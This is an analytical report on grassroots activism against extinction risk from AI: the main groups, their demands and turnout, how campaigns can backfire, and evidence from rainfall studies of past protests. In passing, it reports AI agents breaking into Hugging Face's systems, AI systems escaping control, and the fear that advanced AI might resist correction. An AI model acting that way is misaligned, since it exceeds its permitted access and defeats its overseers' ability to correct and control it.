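# Grassroots activism against extinction-level risk from AI, and how campaigns can backfire

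## The campaigns and what they demand

In grassroots activism against AI, ordinary citizens organise to press governments and companies to slow or halt the most advanced AI work. They march, sign petitions, write letters and meet with representatives. The activists in this report mostly fear extinction-level risk, the chance that advanced AI kills all or nearly all humans, or permanently takes control from them. Their movement is young and still small. PauseAI, its best-known group, held its first protest in May 2023, and in late 2026 a good turnout was a few hundred people.

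Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental work. Campaigners fear extinction because nobody yet knows how to make sure such a system would pursue goals people can live with, and a system more capable than its overseers might resist correction. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for the methods behind modern AI, take this fear seriously, but LeCun does not. Other critics, including the researchers Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI does now.

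Campaigners sometimes overstate how far experts agree. In a press release, PauseAI (2026) quoted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as saying that most experts put the chance of extinction between 10 and 50 percent if companies build superintelligence. The largest survey of AI researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in late 2023, found a median estimate of 5 percent for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, with between a third and a half of respondents giving 10 percent or more. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Russell's assumes that someone has built superintelligence. But campaigners who quote his range as the consensus weaken their case unnecessarily, since 5 percent is already alarming.

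Until about 2023, people worried about extinction from AI relied almost entirely on inside strategies, which meant persuading officials and companies in private. Few tried outside strategies, which put public pressure on the same people. The field was tiny, and many of its members knew researchers at the leading companies personally and wanted their cooperation. A mass campaign also looked hopeless while most voters had never used a chatbot, and people in the field kept worrying that publicity would make the subject partisan or make its experts look like cranks.

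ChatGPT's release in November 2022 weakened the second of those reasons considerably. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. No company paused, but activists now had a demand and a list of signatories who were hard to call fringe.

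### The groups

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, put his job as head of a company on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The group wants an international halt to training AI systems more capable than today's, lasting until developers can show that the next systems are safe. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would decide when that is. *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British chapter's account of itself, says that any sufficiently large group of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman system, which is meant to reassure states that fear being excluded from the benefits. It also says that governments could enforce the agreement because so few companies make the chips that advanced AI needs. The chapter leaves treaty texts to specialists such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group.

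PauseAI's methods are lawful and fairly conventional. It runs training weekends for its volunteers, who march, hand out leaflets, write to politicians and visit them in groups. The British chapter also works directly with members of parliament, and has drafted speeches for them and sent them a briefing on AI safety before a debate. By October 2026 PauseAI had groups in 17 countries, according to *Pull the plug*, a Guardian article reposted by the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva. The whole British operation costs about £100,000 a year, and in spring 2026 it had no funding secured beyond June.

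PauseAI US is separate from PauseAI Global. It grew out of protests that Holly Elmore began organising in San Francisco in 2023. It makes much the same demand and uses much the same methods, directing them at Congress and the American public. The other national chapters belong to a federation that PauseAI Global coordinates and helps to fund, while PauseAI US works with them only informally. Donors and journalists who treat the two as one organisation will misjudge which is responsible for what.

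Stop AI, founded in 2024, broke with PauseAI on both demand and method. It wants a ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most kinds of work), with no provision for resuming development later. Two of its founders, Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, met through PauseAI. Morgan (2026) reports in *Inside the AI resistance* that they bonded over civil resistance and direct action, which PauseAI does not allow. Stop AI members have since gone to jail or court for blocking OpenAI's doors.

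Of these campaigns, ControlAI, a London non-profit that began campaigning in 2023, relies the most on insider methods. It wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence. Its staff brief lawmakers one at a time and ask them to sign a public statement, and it gives the public tools for writing to their representatives. These methods depend little on crowds, so ControlAI hardly appears in the record of marches below.

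Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, leads Stop the AI Race, which marched through San Francisco in March 2026 with what it called a single demand. As Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) quotes it, the head of every major AI company must publicly commit to pausing if every other major company in the world credibly does the same. This promise is easier to obtain than the alternatives. In January, when an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about a collective pause, he answered "I think so." The promise also wouldn't require any company to pause until every other major company had joined.

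By July Trazzi's group had moved beyond its single demand and was calling for an international agreement that would cover China, leave existing systems in use and move researchers to narrower applications and safety work, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reported that in September marchers also wanted the city to declare a local AI state of emergency and employees to leave their jobs. By November the central demand had become a treaty between the United States and China banning superintelligence. Each change can be defended as a response to events, but anyone who joined in March and came back in November would have found the campaign making a different request to a different addressee.

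Unlike the other campaigns, Pull the Plug does not have extinction as its main subject. Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set it up in Britain at the end of 2025, as Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* recounts, and it launched publicly in January 2026. It asks the government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI, in which a jury of ordinary people hears from experts and then votes, and to carry out the assemblies' decisions. An assembly might vote against a pause. Pull the Plug's *About Us* describes the group as not against technology or AI. The group had about 300 members by October, most of them between 20 and 40, and an anonymous backer who works in the AI industry. It is non-violent but favours direct action, and its members have interrupted industry dinners and conferences.

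New groups are still forming. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions launched Irreplaceable in August 2026 to press for federal legislation. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) describes the group's 20 October walkout, with actions across 50 American cities and campuses. Another new group, Ban RSI, wants a worldwide ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable.

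### Turnout

Crowd figures for these marches come from organisers, from reporters, or from reporters repeating organisers. The source can matter, but it hardly does for the early figures because they are so small. A handful of people stood outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels in May 2023. On 13 May 2024 protesters turned out in thirteen countries, according to TIME's *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (2024). The San Francisco event that day drew about a dozen, according to the local public broadcaster KQED. Around 20 PauseAI members met in London's Parliament Square in February 2025, according to Valentine Jones's *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI*.

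Turnout in London then grew quickly. PauseAI claimed more than 300 people for the march of 28 February 2026 past the King's Cross offices of OpenAI and other companies. Transformer estimated 300 at the peak and relayed Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including an assembly afterwards. Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), written by a volunteer, reported "thousands", but no other count is close to that. About 300 is a sound figure, but it covers a coalition. PauseAI UK says that its own supporters and Pull the Plug's came in equal numbers, so perhaps 150 people marched for a pause.

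The San Francisco figures are less certain. Trazzi himself put the March 2026 march at "nearly 200" people, in a post claiming it was the biggest AI safety protest in American history. Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* gave the same number without attribution. Estimates for the larger march on 11 July vary. The San Francisco Chronicle reported over 200, according to the Hindustan Times. Hunter (2026), who was there, wrote "hundreds" in *Photos*, and the Financial Express gave about 400 without a source. The Chronicle's figure is the safest to repeat.

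No San Francisco crowd since then has clearly matched July's:

- On 17 September, a Thursday, local television counted about two dozen people at the start of a march (Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*), while Africanews wrote of dozens.
- On 20 October about two dozen joined the local leg of Irreplaceable's walkout, by KQED's count.
- On 14 November about 150 gathered outside OpenAI, according to enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*, which draws on the news agency AFP. Organisers had announced rallies in some 20 cities.
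- On 19 November, when Anthropic's shares began trading, about 30 people protested outside the Nasdaq exchange in New York and roughly three times as many outside the company's headquarters in San Francisco, as Elbadil's *احتجاجات في نيويورك وسان فرانسيسكو تزامناً مع طرح أنثروبيك المالي الضخم* (2026) reported.

Protesters marched in London again in November. Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper, reported hundreds of people at the demonstration, which PauseAI UK organised, and no more precise count has surfaced. The most recent action was much smaller. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that on 2 December a 22-year-old was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic.

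PauseAI UK believes that its protests double in size about every seven months, and one of its two scenarios for success depends on that trend continuing. Starting from the February march, the trend would put close to 700 people at a London protest by mid-November. "Hundreds" could mean 700 or 250. Turnout in San Francisco doesn't support the trend, even though the half-year after July was full of news that ought to have drawn people out. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

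That news led more people to volunteer, but not obviously to join protests. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face break-in and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. Protests may not have visibly grown partly because organisers now spread their events over many cities, so a count for one city understates the movement's size, and because several of the American events fell on working days. But it may also be that marching takes a day while signing up takes a minute, in which case the sign-up figures are a poor guide to how many people a campaign can call on.

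### What counts as backfire

Even small campaigns can do damage. A campaign backfires when the outcome is worse for its goal than if nobody had run it, and this can happen in five ways.

1. The campaign loses public support, so that people who encounter it end up less willing to slow AI than they would otherwise have been.
2. It causes polarisation: opinion on AI comes to follow party or group loyalty, and politicians on one side can no longer afford to agree.
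3. It brings discredit on allied experts, whose warnings officials start to associate with the campaign's worst moments.
4. A wrong or outdated demand succeeds, and a measure that does little about the risk uses up the political will for a better one.
5. The movement suffers capture, when actors who did not build it turn its support to other ends.

The fourth is the easiest to miss because it looks like a victory to the campaigners. The second and fifth can begin when a protest simply draws people with different causes. Some of the protesters outside Nasdaq in November carried flags calling for an end to wars and to the American immigration enforcement agency, as well as for a freeze on AI. A passer-by could reasonably have concluded that a freeze was a left-wing cause.

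A campaign that has no effect has not backfired. If two dozen people protest outside a conference and no voter or lawmaker hears of it, they have lost a few hours and the risk is unchanged. Funders then have a reason to spend their money elsewhere, and the group can try something different next month. A party-line split over AI would be much harder to reverse, and it would also hinder campaigns that had no part in causing it.

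It is difficult to tell whether a campaign helped or backfired, because that depends on what would have happened without it. Support for a pause might fall after a march because the economy worsened or a rival country announced a new system, even though the march slowed the fall. Support might also rise because of alarming news, even though a badly judged protest kept it from rising further.

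## How public pressure is meant to lower the risk

A campaign's theory of change is the chain of causes by which it expects its actions to achieve its goal. For AI the chain is long, and it starts with marches, letters and petitions, which are meant to make more people worry about AI. Campaigners then organise some of these people into a constituency, a body of voters whom politicians can see and count. Once politicians find that acting on AI helps them more than it hurts them, they pass a law or negotiate a treaty. Companies then slow down or take more care, which makes extinction less likely.

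Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes of PauseAI gave the fullest version of this argument in a 2026 fundraising statement. They ask the reader to picture a policy expert briefing a member of the European Parliament. The briefing is good and she more or less believes it, but afterwards she does nothing. To act, she would have to fight an industry her own government is courting, over an issue her constituents never write to her about. Da Rui and Fournes think she would act if she had spent the previous six months hearing from voters who cared enough to remember the issue at the next election, but not if she were simply given a better briefing.

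They say they met this problem at a conference they held in the European Parliament in February 2026, where Saskia Bricmont, an MEP, agreed with them but asked for more public support. PauseAI's account from the time, *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, is a little different. In it, Bricmont proposes working with the heads of AI companies on a framework and says that political momentum for a moratorium is growing. It doesn't include a request for public support. She may well have made one in conversation, but the argument relies heavily on this anecdote, and the people telling it were using it to raise money.

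Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, uses an example from that field to explain why politicians who privately agree about the risk don't say so publicly. A fund manager who loses money when everyone else does can blame the market, but one who is alone in losing money also loses clients. Politicians who speak up early about extinction are in the second manager's position. With a visible constituency behind them, they would no longer be alone, so being wrong would hurt them less.

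Da Rui and Fournes think an international pause needs five conditions:

1. The public visibly supports it, so that leaders gain by signing.
2. Experts and other influential people agree that pausing is the responsible course.
3. Several major powers want an agreement enough to make staying out unattractive.
4. Specialists have a technical and legal framework ready to use.
5. Somebody is able to turn a sudden opening, almost certainly one that some event creates, into political action.

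Da Rui and Fournes claim that PauseAI can supply the public support, the political will in major powers and the readiness to act when an opening comes. They leave expert agreement and the framework mostly to others. Their claim about major powers is the weakest. PauseAI Global has no organised presence in Asia, and PauseAI US is a separate organisation, so the federation has little direct influence over either of the governments that matter most. Da Rui and Fournes answer that a treaty needs a respected government to convene the talks, as Britain did for the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, and other governments whose voters have made attending worthwhile. That is plausible, but it only explains how the two powers might come to the talks, not why they would agree to a treaty.

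The argument for organising in advance is stronger. Da Rui and Fournes borrow the idea of a "moment of the whirlwind" from the writers Mark and Paul Engler. In such a moment, an event briefly brings far more people into a movement than it normally has. Training organisers and founding local groups takes months, so a movement that starts from nothing after the event will probably miss the moment.

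The summer of 2026 was a fair test of Da Rui and Fournes's claim about mobilising people and changing policy. Formosa Deportiva reported that PauseAI held protests in Paris, London and Berlin in the week of Jacob Coxon's warning. It could hardly have done so without existing chapters. *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), a petition from the general campaign group WeMove Europe, also called on the EU to lead efforts towards a temporary pause, citing three incidents of AI systems escaping control within a few weeks. So an existing organisation can use a crisis even if it isn't devoted to AI. But nobody obtained a binding law in the United States, where Donald Trump announced that he wanted companies to "self-police". Da Rui and Fournes could fairly reply that PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 since 2023 and was much too small to do better. In that case, the summer supports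 only the part of their claim about mobilising people, and leaves open whether mobilised people change policy.

### From worry to political cost

Worry about AI is already common. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites polling in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), more than eight in ten of 1,004 likely American voters backed human oversight of AI. That figure is probably too high, because the institute campaigns on the issue and had respondents choose between pairs of opposing statements. But even if actual support is much lower, a campaign doesn't have to start by persuading a hostile public.

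Few people who worry about AI tell a politician. A co-founder of PauseAI Australia recalls that the first political staffers he met told him no constituent had ever raised AI with them. He found this hard to believe, since about four fifths of Australians were telling pollsters they worried about AI's downsides. This gap suggests that extra effort would do the most good in organising, as da Rui and Fournes also argue.

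They say that representatives look past the wording of a letter to the commitment behind it, because someone who has taken the time to write will also remember the issue when voting. But PauseAI's own tool for writing to representatives lets a supporter send a personalised email in under a minute. More people will use it because it is so quick, but for the same reason each email will be weaker evidence that its sender cares about the issue.

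It's also unclear what the organised voters would press for. Another founder of the Australian chapter estimates that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other grievances about AI. If a politician responds with a law on data centres, the campaign will have changed that politician's incentives without reducing the risk of extinction.

PauseAI's best results so far owe more to access than to electoral pressure. The British chapter proposed and helped to organise a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall in December 2025, and hoped that the contacts would help it to amend a cybersecurity bill, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. The German chapter has briefed over 40 members of the Bundestag. In Tasmania, a volunteer's single letter was enough to get the offer of a meeting. These are good returns for tiny groups, and they show that many politicians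 will listen. They don't show that any politician feared losing votes. (Whether protests move votes is a question for the research on past protests.)

Politicians also sometimes act before voters press them. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits insiders with safety provisions in the EU's AI Act, and their approach with President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and the British AI Security Institute. Da Rui and Fournes themselves mention international restrictions on human cloning, which governments agreed on without a strong constituency. When critics raised the American administration's executive ban on Fable, an Anthropic model, Fournes conceded that it would be too strong to say policymakers never act without public pressure. He claims more narrowly that politicians' existing incentives won't produce a lasting international pause, which would hurt a rich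 industry and frustrate governments that want to lead in AI.

He adds that measures without public backing are easy to undo. Trump rescinded Biden's order, and when the Transformer piece was written, the EU was preparing to weaken and delay parts of its Act. This seems to me the strongest part of the argument. Public backing might be worth having even if insiders write and pass every law themselves, because it would make those laws harder to repeal.

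### Does policy follow public opinion?

All this assumes that politicians respond to ordinary voters. The best-known evidence that they don't is a 2014 study by the American political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, which compared the influence of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups. It used survey questions Gilens had collected about 1,779 proposed policies from 1981 to 2002. For each policy, he had estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income and checked whether it became law within four years. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens had "little or no independent influence". They concluded the same about mass-based interest groups, which is roughly what PauseAI hopes to become.

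The word "independent" matters because middle-income Americans fairly often got the policies they favoured, but Gilens and Page thought this was because affluent Americans favoured them too. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, stressed that this is a causal claim based on data in which the two groups' preferences are highly correlated. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, looked at how often the rich prevailed when the groups disagreed. They found only 185 such policies, as Reason's *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy* reported, and the middle-income group won on 47 percent of them.

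To tell the affluent and the poor apart, Gilens set aside every policy on which their support differed by 10 percentage points or less. In a newer criticism, *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) argues that this step created a statistical illusion known as Simpson's paradox. The remaining policies can be split into those that the affluent liked more than the poor did and those that they liked less. Within each set, policies with more support from either group were more likely to pass. But the policies that the affluent preferred passed more often overall, and these tend to have low support among the poor. Pooling the two sets therefore cancelled out most of the apparent influence of the poor and exaggerated that of the affluent.

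Enns then measured the public as a whole and found that policy did follow its preferences, even after allowing for the positions of business and mass-based groups. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked him whether this changed the political conclusion, given that the rich still seem to rule. Enns agreed that political influence rises steeply among the very rich, but pointed out that Gilens's data stop at incomes well below theirs. He objects to the lesson many readers drew, that the general public can do nothing.

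Gilens and Page's study does not prove that public pressure on AI is useless, nor does Enns's prove that it works. Opinion and policy can move together because politicians persuade voters, or because both react to the same events. In either case, a campaign that shifted opinion would not necessarily shift the law.

Campaigners can also reply that public opinion matters more on salient issues, meaning those that weigh heavily with people when they vote or act. A collection of 1,779 poll questions is bound to include many on issues that would change hardly anyone's vote, and politicians can safely ignore opinion on those. The sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed the research in 2003 and concluded that opinion affects policy more when an issue is salient. This supports da Rui and Fournes's plan, which is largely to get people to give more weight to an opinion they already hold.

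But a prominent issue also attracts opponents. Transformer reported that Leading the Future, a network of American political action committees, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the AI industry's agenda. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. PauseAI's total spending over three years is less than one percent of that amount.

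### Would a pause lower the risk?

A common objection is that if public pressure leads a government to act, the wrong people would benefit. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, warned that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It noted that the head of Alibaba had announced a path to superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment. Likewise, if the most careful company stops and a careless one takes the lead, a successful campaign may have raised the chance of extinction.

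Protesters tend to agree that slowing AI safely would take an international treaty. At the San Francisco rally in November 2026, former software engineer Zack M. Davis told AFP that if only Anthropic slowed, OpenAI would gain the lead, and if only the United States slowed, China would, so only a treaty would work, enikos.gr reported. PauseAI has reached the same conclusion. It says it used its Brussels demonstration in February to ask the EU to open negotiations for a global treaty. That month's London march asked company heads to back a pause, which PauseAI presented as a step towards binding international rules. In May, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a draft agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

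This answers the objection to demanding a treaty, but politicians may deliver something else. A treaty on superintelligence needs both the United States and China, while a legislature can pass a domestic law by itself, so a politician who wants credit with worried voters will be tempted by the law. WeMove Europe's petition, for example, asks for a treaty and for several measures the EU could take alone, such as making companies prove that their most powerful systems are safe before building or releasing them. Whether such a law would help depends on whom it slowed. A country with a long lead could safely accept some delay, but one level with a careless rival might not be able to.

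The United States is a powerful opponent of the treaty. At the AI summit in India in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, said that the country "totally" rejected global governance of AI. According to PauseAI, Fournes replied in Brussels that other countries had built the Paris climate agreement despite years of American resistance, and that European privacy law had changed data practices worldwide without American participation. Neither precedent fits very well. American companies follow European privacy law because they want European customers, and they could keep those customers while training whatever they liked at home. His argument about chips is better. The machines that make advanced chips come from ASML in the Netherlands and use German optics, so Europe could restrict the supply of new chips, though it couldn't so easily reach those already in American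 data centres.

Roussel and colleagues use game theory to work out when a moratorium would serve a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe that ruins both. The result depends heavily on how bad their leaders think the catastrophe would be, compared with the benefit of winning safely. If leaders rate the harm low and the states are evenly matched, both race. If they rate it very high, both pause of their own accord. In between, each state would pause if it could trust the other to, and a treaty with inspections could provide that trust. In another case, the leading state pauses and the other races to overtake it.

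A simplified calculation, made for this report, shows why beliefs about the risk matter. Count a safe win as 1, a safe loss as 0 and a catastrophe as −*C*. If two equal rivals both pause, each keeps an even chance of eventually winning safely, which is worth 0.5. Suppose a state that cheats is sure to win the race but takes the 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Cheating is then worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, which falls below 0.5 once *C* passes about 2.3. Almost anyone would call extinction more than 2.3 times as bad as victory is good. But if leaders believe the risk is 1 percent, cheating is worth 0.99 − 0.01*C* and beats pausing until *C* reaches 49. A treaty is therefore much more stable if leaders believe the experts' warnings, and a campaign that made those experts look foolish would weaken it.

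Roussel and colleagues admit that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium, and that one could fail for lack of ways to verify compliance. They also assume that pausing is perfectly safe. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, and their paper has not been peer reviewed. I would use the paper only to rebut the claim that racing is always in a state's interest.

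Even a treaty to pause AI development that everyone obeyed might lower the risk less than hoped. Chips and research ideas could accumulate during the pause, allowing companies to advance quickly once it ended, and safety researchers would have only existing systems to study. Supporters reply that the pause should end only when developers can show that the next systems are safe, and that existing systems are so poorly understood that researchers would have plenty to do. This is persuasive if governments hold to the condition. If they lifted the pause on a fixed date or out of impatience, its main benefit would be extra time. That time would be valuable, but how much it lowered the risk would depend on what researchers did with it.

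### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a campaign has a 0.5 chance of building a constituency that would not otherwise exist. If it does, there is a 0.3 chance that politicians' incentives change. If they change, there is a 0.2 chance of a treaty, and if there is a treaty, there is a 0.3 chance that it slows dangerous development. Multiplying the four gives the chance that the campaign slows dangerous development in this way, which is 0.009, or slightly less than one in a hundred.

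If a campaign has a 0.9 percent chance of success, and success would cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, the expected reduction is 0.009 × 10, or 0.09 points. A 5 percent chance that the campaign backfires and raises the risk by 1 point would offset 0.05 points of that, leaving a net reduction of 0.04 points. A 9 percent chance of backfire would offset all of it.

| Change to the example | Expected gain (points) | Expected harm (points) | Net (points) |
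|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.090 | 0.050 | +0.040 |
| Double any one of the four links | 0.180 | 0.050 | +0.130 |
| Halve any one of the four links | 0.045 | 0.050 | −0.005 |
| Success cuts the risk by 5 points instead of 10 | 0.045 | 0.050 | −0.005 |
| Chance of backfire is 9 percent | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Backfire adds 2 points instead of 1 | 0.090 | 0.100 | −0.010 |

A net gain of 0.04 points is one chance in 2,500 of averting extinction, equivalent to about 3.2 million lives in a world of eight billion people. This is why supporters will back a campaign they expect to fail. By the same arithmetic, a small net harm is just as serious, and the table shows how little has to change for a gain to become a harm.

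The expected gain is the product of the four estimates, so halving any one of them halves the gain. Adding the same amount to a smaller estimate helps more, though. Raising the chance of a treaty from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the expected gain by half, while raising the chance of building a constituency from 0.5 to 0.6 increases it by only a fifth. Errors also compound, and few people could claim to know any of these numbers to within 30 percent. If all four true values were 30 percent lower than the guesses, the expected gain would be about 0.02 points, and if all four were 30 percent higher, it would be about 0.26.

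Multiplying the probabilities along one path to a treaty also leaves out other ways the campaign could succeed, so a funder who looks only at the treaty may undervalue it. Da Rui and Fournes say that their constituency would help any serious safety policy, including ones well short of a pause. Suppose that the constituency, once built, had a 10 percent chance of securing a modest law that cut the risk by half a point. That would add 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.025 points, and raise the net gain by more than half.

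Estimates from people close to the campaigns are weak evidence. Fournes is more than 80 percent confident that PauseAI could build a large and effective movement in under two years with ten times the money, but he is trying to raise that money and so has a reason to be optimistic. One of the Australian organisers started with a gut feeling that a pause treaty had about a 15 percent chance, and has since raised that to a figure still well below 50 percent. That is the chance of a treaty happening for any reason, while the example needs the chance that the campaign causes one. A prospective donor guessed that a treaty was three times as likely to come about through American policymakers as through Australian ones, but admitted having no evidence for the number.

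Better evidence for the later links will be hard to find. Researchers can learn something about public concern and votes by comparing towns that had protests with towns that didn't, but they can't observe the world both with and without an AI treaty, and no country has yet signed one that halts frontier development. The size of a backfire is just as hard to estimate. The 1 point in the example might stand for a party split that delays a treaty by several years, and estimating that harm would require knowing how likely the treaty had been and how dangerous the extra years were.

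## What studies of past protests show

Researchers have measured one early part of this chain, the step from protests to votes, better than the rest. Comparing places that had big protests with places that had small ones can mislead, because protesters and supporters tend to live in the same places. Daniel Hungerman, an economist who studied the first Earth Day in 1970, gave an example on the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*. Boulder, Colorado, probably had a much bigger celebration than Gary, Indiana, but it would be a mistake to attribute every later difference between the two to Earth Day, because people in Boulder may have cared more about the environment all along.

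Adjusting for income, race and past elections removes some of this difference, but researchers can't adjust for factors that weren't recorded. If opinion in a county was already moving, that may have brought both more people to the protest and more votes to the protesters' side. Researchers would then attribute to the protest a change it didn't cause.

### How the rainfall method works

People are less likely to protest in the rain, and whether it rains on a given day has nothing to do with their politics. Rain therefore creates a natural experiment, in which chance makes some protests smaller than they would have been.

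1. Choose a day on which people planned to protest all over a country, preferably a fixed date that organisers couldn't move to suit the weather.
2. Use past records to work out how likely rain was in each county on that date. Wet and dry regions may vote differently for other reasons, so the fair comparison is between counties that had the same chance of rain, where some got it and others didn't.
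3. Check that rain actually made the protests smaller.
4. Check that rain on the day doesn't "predict" how the counties voted at earlier elections. It can't have affected those, so if it predicts them, the counties differed to begin with.
5. Compare how the rainy and dry counties voted afterwards.
6. To estimate the effect of each protester, divide the difference in votes by the difference in turnout.

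The division in step 6 relies on the extra assumption that rain changed later votes only by keeping people away. Rain may also have made the rally miserable for those who came, or kept reporters at home, in which case the division overstates each protester's effect on the vote. The comparison in step 5 doesn't need this assumption, so it is the safer guide to whether a successful protest matters.

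Another difficulty is that rain falls on whole regions at once. If a storm soaks three neighbouring states where opinion happens to be moving for an unrelated reason, several hundred counties will seem to show that rain changed votes, when there has been only one coincidence. If researchers count those counties as separate observations, their margin of error will be far too small. They usually deal with this by treating the counties in each state as a group, or by allowing for correlation between nearby counties.

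Placebo dates are a more direct check. The researcher pretends the protest happened on another day and repeats the calculation with that day's rain, which should predict nothing. Repeating this for hundreds of dates shows how often real weather, with its regional patterns, produces a result as large as the true one by chance. If this happens often, either the margin of error is too small or the rain is a proxy for some other factor.

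### The Tea Party

*Do Political Protests Matter* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) applied the method to the Tea Party, a conservative and libertarian movement that opposed the Obama administration's spending and taxes. Its supporters rallied across the United States on 15 April 2009, the income tax filing deadline. The sample has 2,758 counties and 542 rallies, which drew 815 people on average. At least a tenth of an inch of rain fell that day in 588 of the counties.

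Rain cut protest turnout by 0.082 percent of the population, about half the average turnout. In the November 2010 House elections, the share of the population voting Republican was 1.04 percentage points higher where it had stayed dry. Dividing 1.04 by 0.082 gives nearly 13 extra Republican votes for each extra protester. Using unrounded data, Madestam and colleagues estimated 12.59 votes, with a standard error of 4.21 and therefore a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 21.

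The number of Democratic votes hardly changed. This suggests the rallies worked mostly by getting sympathetic people to vote, which is encouraging for da Rui and Fournes, who also want to organise people who already agree with them. But opinion also shifted. A few weeks before the election, people in dry districts were 5.7 percentage points more likely to strongly support the Tea Party, a view held by only 12 percent of the whole sample. The movement also grew, with dry counties having about 13 percent more local organisers and roughly twice the turnout at the next year's rallies.

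Politicians responded too. In 2010, House members from dry districts scored three to four points higher on a 100-point scale of conservative voting, or about one more conservative vote out of the 24 counted. Democrats in dry districts were also about 9 percentage points more likely to retire. This is the best evidence so far that mobilising people can change policy, which the events of summer 2026 left unclear. But a representative who changes one vote on an ordinary bill risks much less than a government that signs a treaty restraining its own industry.

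The study's findings held up well when checked. Rain on the day of the rallies did not predict votes in 2008, before the rallies took place. Madestam and colleagues also tried 627 placebo dates, which were April days between 1980 and 2008 when at least a tenth of the counties had rain. For the Republican share of the vote, 9.1 percent of these dates gave a result at least as large as the real one in either direction. The standard calculation implies about 3 percent, so regional weather had made the result look more certain than it was. When they combined all their outcomes, from donations to votes in Congress, only 2.9 percent of the placebo dates gave a result as large as the real one, which makes chance an unlikely explanation for the results as a whole.

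### Four more natural experiments

Wasow (2020) studied black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Because there was less violence where it rained, he used rainfall to estimate the effect of the riots that followed the assassination of Martin Luther King in April 1968. He estimates that violent protest reduced the Democrats' share of the white vote by about 5.6 points in that November's presidential election. The standard error is 2.5 points, so the true loss could plausibly be from under 1 point to about 10. An earlier version of the paper gave a range of 1.6 to 7.9 points. In an interview quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Do Violent Protests Get Results?*, Wasow said that only rain in the week after the assassination predicted the shift.

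He also found that the Democratic vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 points in counties near non-violent protests. Unlike his estimate for violence, this one doesn't use rain. He compared similar counties, and the ones with protests may already have been moving towards the Democrats. People often overlook this difference when they cite the two results together as proof that peaceful protest helps and violence hurts. The political scientist Ryan Enos, speaking to Stanford Social Innovation Review, warned against applying the findings to the present, because racial tension was near its peak in the 1960s and the riots were far more destructive than recent ones.

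In a less well-known working paper, economists studied a non-violent protest from the same year, the Poor People's Campaign, which King had planned before his death. They compared how voting changed in counties where its protesters stopped and in counties where they didn't. They found no discernible effect on average in the congressional elections of 1968 or 1970. In the South, where opinion was most hostile to civil rights, the Democratic vote and turnout both fell. So peaceful protest can apparently backfire where most people oppose the cause. Campaigners against AI have some reason to think they're in a better position, since polls suggest most people already want more caution.

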